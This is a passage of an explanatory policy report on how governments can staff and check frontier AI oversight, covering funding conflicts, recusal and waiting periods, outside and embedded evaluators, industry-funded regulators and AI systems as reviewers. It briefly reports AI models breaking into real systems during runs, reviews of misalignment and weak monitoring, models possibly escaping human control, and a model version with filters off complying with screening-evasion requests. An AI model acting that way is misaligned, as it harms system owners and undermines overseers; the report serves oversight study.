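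The critics' case depends on a series of funding ties. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from the foundation Open Philanthropy, almost its only funder. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

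In 2024, Republican senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies about their use of the borrowing law for AI policy. He said there were "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organizations' funders, and claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had used it to hire AI experts too.

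The documents do not show that Moskovitz or Anthropic directed Buchanan's work. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the foundation was not ultimately paying for the White House job. Anthropic's letter came years after Buchanan started. Supporting the same policy is not evidence of control, since donors often fund people who already agree with them.

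That last point addresses the charge of corruption, but a milder concern remains. If one foundation pays for much of the research on AI policy, it helps decide which experts are available when a government needs them, even if every one of them is honest. Having several funders would reduce that influence more than investigating individual officials would.

International bodies face similar complaints. In September 2026, the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its AI panel after an investigation into members' ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026).

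### What the remedies cost

**Divestment** means selling shares in the companies one oversees. It removes the direct financial interest, but not friendships or hopes of a future job. It can also cost recruits their unvested shares and any later rise in price. American law lets federal officials who have to sell postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Selling may not satisfy politicians, though. Collin Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and still lost the US center's top job within days.

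**Recusal** lets officials keep their shares or second job but excludes them from certain decisions. Britain tried it in 2026 with Matt Clifford, the chair of the research funding agency ARIA, who was about to join Anthropic. The science minister told Parliament's science committee in a letter that officials learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to receive ARIA's confidential information in a way it could exploit.

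Clifford decided to resign from ARIA four days after his appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. The committee's chair had called the appointment "a clear conflict of interest" on 4 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out. He agreed to stay until 6 November under tighter rules, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic.

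ARIA's chair could have avoided AI because the agency funds many kinds of science, but the director of an AI institute could not. Recusal is also a problem for ordinary testers, because it reduces the number of already scarce specialists available for a test. If an institute had six biology specialists and three had recently left OpenAI, only the other three could test OpenAI's models. The House of Commons committee asked ministers whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to manage, and for the head of a testing body the answer is probably yes.

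**Waiting periods** delay an official's move to industry or limit what they can do there. Former SEC staff can never represent a client on a matter they personally handled. Senior officials also can't appear before the agency for any client for a year after they leave, though POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that they can still give advice behind the scenes.

A ban on taking the job at all would be stricter and far more costly. A tester who earned £145,000 a year at UK AISI for two years and then had to spend a year without pay would average about £97,000 a year over the three years. The tester's skills would also go out of date in that year, because AI changes quickly. deHaan and colleagues expect that an agency that closed the revolving door would have to pay more or would find it harder to attract the best lawyers. AI institutes already struggle to match industry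 pay, so a narrower rule would make more sense for most testers, such as barring them for a year from contacting their old institute on the company's behalf.

**Disclosure** burdens recruits the least. For two years after leaving, former SEC staff must file a notice when they represent a client before the agency. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door*, they filed 789 notices over five years, some within days of leaving. Disclosure lets others look for a pattern of favors, though it doesn't prevent them, and deHaan and colleagues used these notices to trace lawyers' careers. An AI institute could publish which developers its senior staff have worked for and where they go next.

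**Mixed teams** pair a company's former employees with people who have no ties to it. The former employees know how the company builds its models, and their colleagues check their conclusions. This keeps scarce experts working on the models they know best. But the colleagues need the skill and time to disagree, or the check becomes a formality, like the supervisors' reviews at the patent office. Small institutes may not have enough specialists for this.

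### The rules in London and Brussels

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so general civil service rules apply to them. They must declare shareholdings that could benefit from their official position, and their department can tell them to sell. For one or two years after leaving, depending on seniority, they need approval for jobs that overlap with their official work. The government can attach conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

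The EU AI Office applies the Staff Regulations that cover all EU institutions. Officials may not own a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to impair their independence, and they must not handle matters in which they have such an interest. For two years after leaving, they must tell the institution about any new job. The institution can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. In principle, the institution also bans senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for one year after they leave.

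Most of these duties also apply to contract staff, and the AI Office hires many of its specialists on contracts that last six years at most. A specialist who has spent those years examining one developer's models may need the Commission's consent to take the job that best fits their skills. If the Commission often refuses, fewer specialists will apply to the AI Office.

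## Can governments buy or borrow the expertise instead?

A government that can't hire or keep enough specialists could rely on people it doesn't employ. Outside groups already test frontier models before release, the heads of two leading developers have proposed more formal arrangements, and AI systems now do some of the checking. But someone in government still has to judge whether the work is good, which may take many of the same skills.

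### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators already have the skills and can start quickly. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, access to its unreleased model GPT-6.2 Astra, and received preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection while another still worked.

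It is harder to judge a company's whole argument that its models are safe. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, has done this several times for Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. A minister who read only the conclusions would not have known that METR disagreed with the company about the strength of the survey evidence.

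In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR that October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's broader claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it could rise with the next model.

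This review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

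METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but its readers can't check much of the reasoning, as government specialists with a legal right to see the evidence could.

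Evaluators also need to stay on good terms with the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which could withdraw without the public finding out. METR admits that its working relationships affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this is a reason to trust it. But a government can't count on every evaluator to be so candid.

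A government could reduce this pressure by letting evaluators use its legal powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so they don't need the developer's goodwill.

An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI developers don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Legal access does not solve this problem with "auditing" AI companies. A government that hires an evaluator for this kind of risk is mostly buying expert judgment, so it needs somebody who can question that judgment.

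### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, so they can see more than they could from outside. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. The November proposal would also let the government block risky training.

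An embedded evaluator could read a company's original analysis, whereas the FAA received only a summary of Boeing's. Even the prospect of outside scrutiny can help. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January.

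Embedding evaluators in companies has some of the weaknesses of Boeing's delegated certification. Boeing employed the people who acted for the FAA, and embedded evaluators would at least have a different employer. But they would work alongside the company's staff every day, and might come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. They would also need a way to take a concern directly to the government, whereas Boeing's procedures required concerns to be settled inside the company first.

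David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Suspicion is reasonable when a company helps write the rules for its own industry, especially if it already follows some of them and its competitors don't. But a power to block training would apply to Anthropic too. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, although the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

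### Regulators paid by the industry

A private regulator doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would oversee the private bodies.

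On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related proposal for a standards body funded by AI developers. Developers would at first give it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped it would be running by the end of the year. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support for the idea.

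The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Amodei prefers a federal agency closer to the FAA, with the power to block a release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The main difference is whether the government alone makes the final decision.

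FINRA shows that industry money can solve the pay problem. It has paid its chief executive around $3 million a year, more than ten times the salary of the SEC's chair. But good pay did not ensure that it caught fraud. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that at least five sources had warned it about Allen Stanford's investment scheme between 2003 and 2005, years before the scheme collapsed. FINRA's staff had been unsure whether they had authority over the products. This is weak evidence against industry funding, though, because SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997 and the SEC was also slow to act.

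There is better evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories polluted less.

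The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. Still, the experiment suggests that developers should not choose their own certifier. Under Ball's plan, if several certifiers competed for customers, a developer could choose the most lenient one. A government could withdraw a lenient certifier's authorization, but only if it had people who could recognize leniency.

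An AI version of FINRA would depend heavily on a handful of companies, as would an AI regulator funded by user fees. It also probably could not impose its strongest penalties alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA likely could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a government agency would need specialists to review such penalties.

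### Specialists on call

Governments could also keep a reserve of specialists who hold other jobs and call them up in an emergency. A 2025 report on surge capacity for AI argued that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at market pay would cost too much. Since emergencies are rare, much of that money would go to specialists waiting for one.

The cost argument is sound for hundreds of specialists but much weaker for a core team. A few star researchers reportedly earned $1 million each in 2018. At that pay, 300 specialists would cost $300 million a year, or 30 times the US center's annual funding. Forty specialists, about the number needed to test models in UK AISI's five subjects, would cost $40 million a year, roughly half of that institute's budget.

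In 1986, savings-bank regulators could send help to the ninth district because eleven other districts had permanent staff to lend. AI oversight has no similar pool of staff, since many of the people with the right skills work for the developers. In June 2025, for example, the US Army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. If an emergency involved an OpenAI model, the reservists who knew it best would be investigating their own employer at the time OpenAI also needed them most.

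A reserve also can't notice that an emergency has begun. UK AISI's own security staff noticed the July 2026 incident, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. Clearing and briefing outsiders would take days unless the government had done most of it in advance. A reserve would be more useful afterward, for large, well-defined tasks such as reading the institute's 40,000 old transcripts.

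### AI systems as testers

AI can already do that kind of reading on a scale that would be impractical for government staff. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. People spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 900 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

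That is encouraging, but finding known cases is easier than finding unfamiliar ones. The earlier search, which also used AI agents, missed transcripts because it didn't cover all the runs with internet access. Someone had to notice that gap, which more reading would not have fixed.

Evaluators also have to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

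Sixty percent of 92 is about 55 pairs, and guessing would get 46 right on average. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from luck. Baig and colleagues also found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work. General ability seems to be a poor guide to this skill.

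The human figure comes from four researchers who first judged each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people from different pairs, so nobody could raise it by giving in to their partner.

| Judgments compared | Estimated agreement among researchers |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53 percent |
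| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68 percent |
| Final benchmark, which also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale | 77 percent |

So the benchmark contains the cases on which experts agree most. Before discussing the cases with each other, they agreed only slightly more often than if each had tossed a coin. Their agreement also doesn't prove they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A government that buys advice therefore has reason to ask several outside experts and have them discuss their differences, rather than rely on one.

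Models may be better at other parts of the job. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at designing experiments, and the best model beat the expert baseline. But when Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch's standard for employees. An institute could reasonably let models draft experiments and read transcripts while people choose the questions and check the answers.

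AI reviewers also create a new problem for independence from industry, because the companies under review make many of the best ones. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. A government could instead use a competitor's model, or one that anyone can download. It could also test a reviewer by hiding known faults in the material, such as ten transcripts with cheating among a hundred honest ones, and counting how many the reviewer finds. Specialists would have to create convincing faults, but one set could test many reviewers.

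### How many specialists must a government keep?

Checking outside work takes fewer people than doing all of it. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests and gets five badly wrong. If government staff choose ten at random and repeat them, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the five is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) ≈ 0.69

Redoing a fifth of the work therefore gives about a 69 percent chance of catching a careless or biased evaluator. But this works only if the staff are skilled enough to get a different result when the first one was wrong. If they elicit the model's abilities as poorly as the evaluator did, they will repeat the mistake. Repeating tests also can't reveal a danger that the original tests didn't cover.

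To commission testing, a government needs people who can decide what to test and spot a poor proposal. It could hire ten specialists, two for each of UK AISI's five subjects, so that it can get a second opinion on each. Judging by the size of the teams on UK AISI's reports, another five or six people could repeat selected tests. About four more could handle statistics, security and access to models. The total would be roughly 20 people, about half the 35 to 45 needed to do the testing in-house.

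This is a rough estimate and probably a minimum. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, and they still lost track of one critical system at a single company. With only two people per subject, one resignation would also leave nobody to give a second opinion. Outside evaluators reduce the number of staff a government needs, but it still needs its most experienced ones, because repeating a difficult test and finding its flaws takes at least as much skill as running it.

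A government needs legal authority as well as skill to overrule an outside evaluator. If the evaluator clears a model and the government's biologists disagree, the biologists need access to the model to run their own test, and an official needs the power to delay the release while they run it. The company that developed the model will bring experts to argue that the government is wrong, so the official will need specialists who can answer them.
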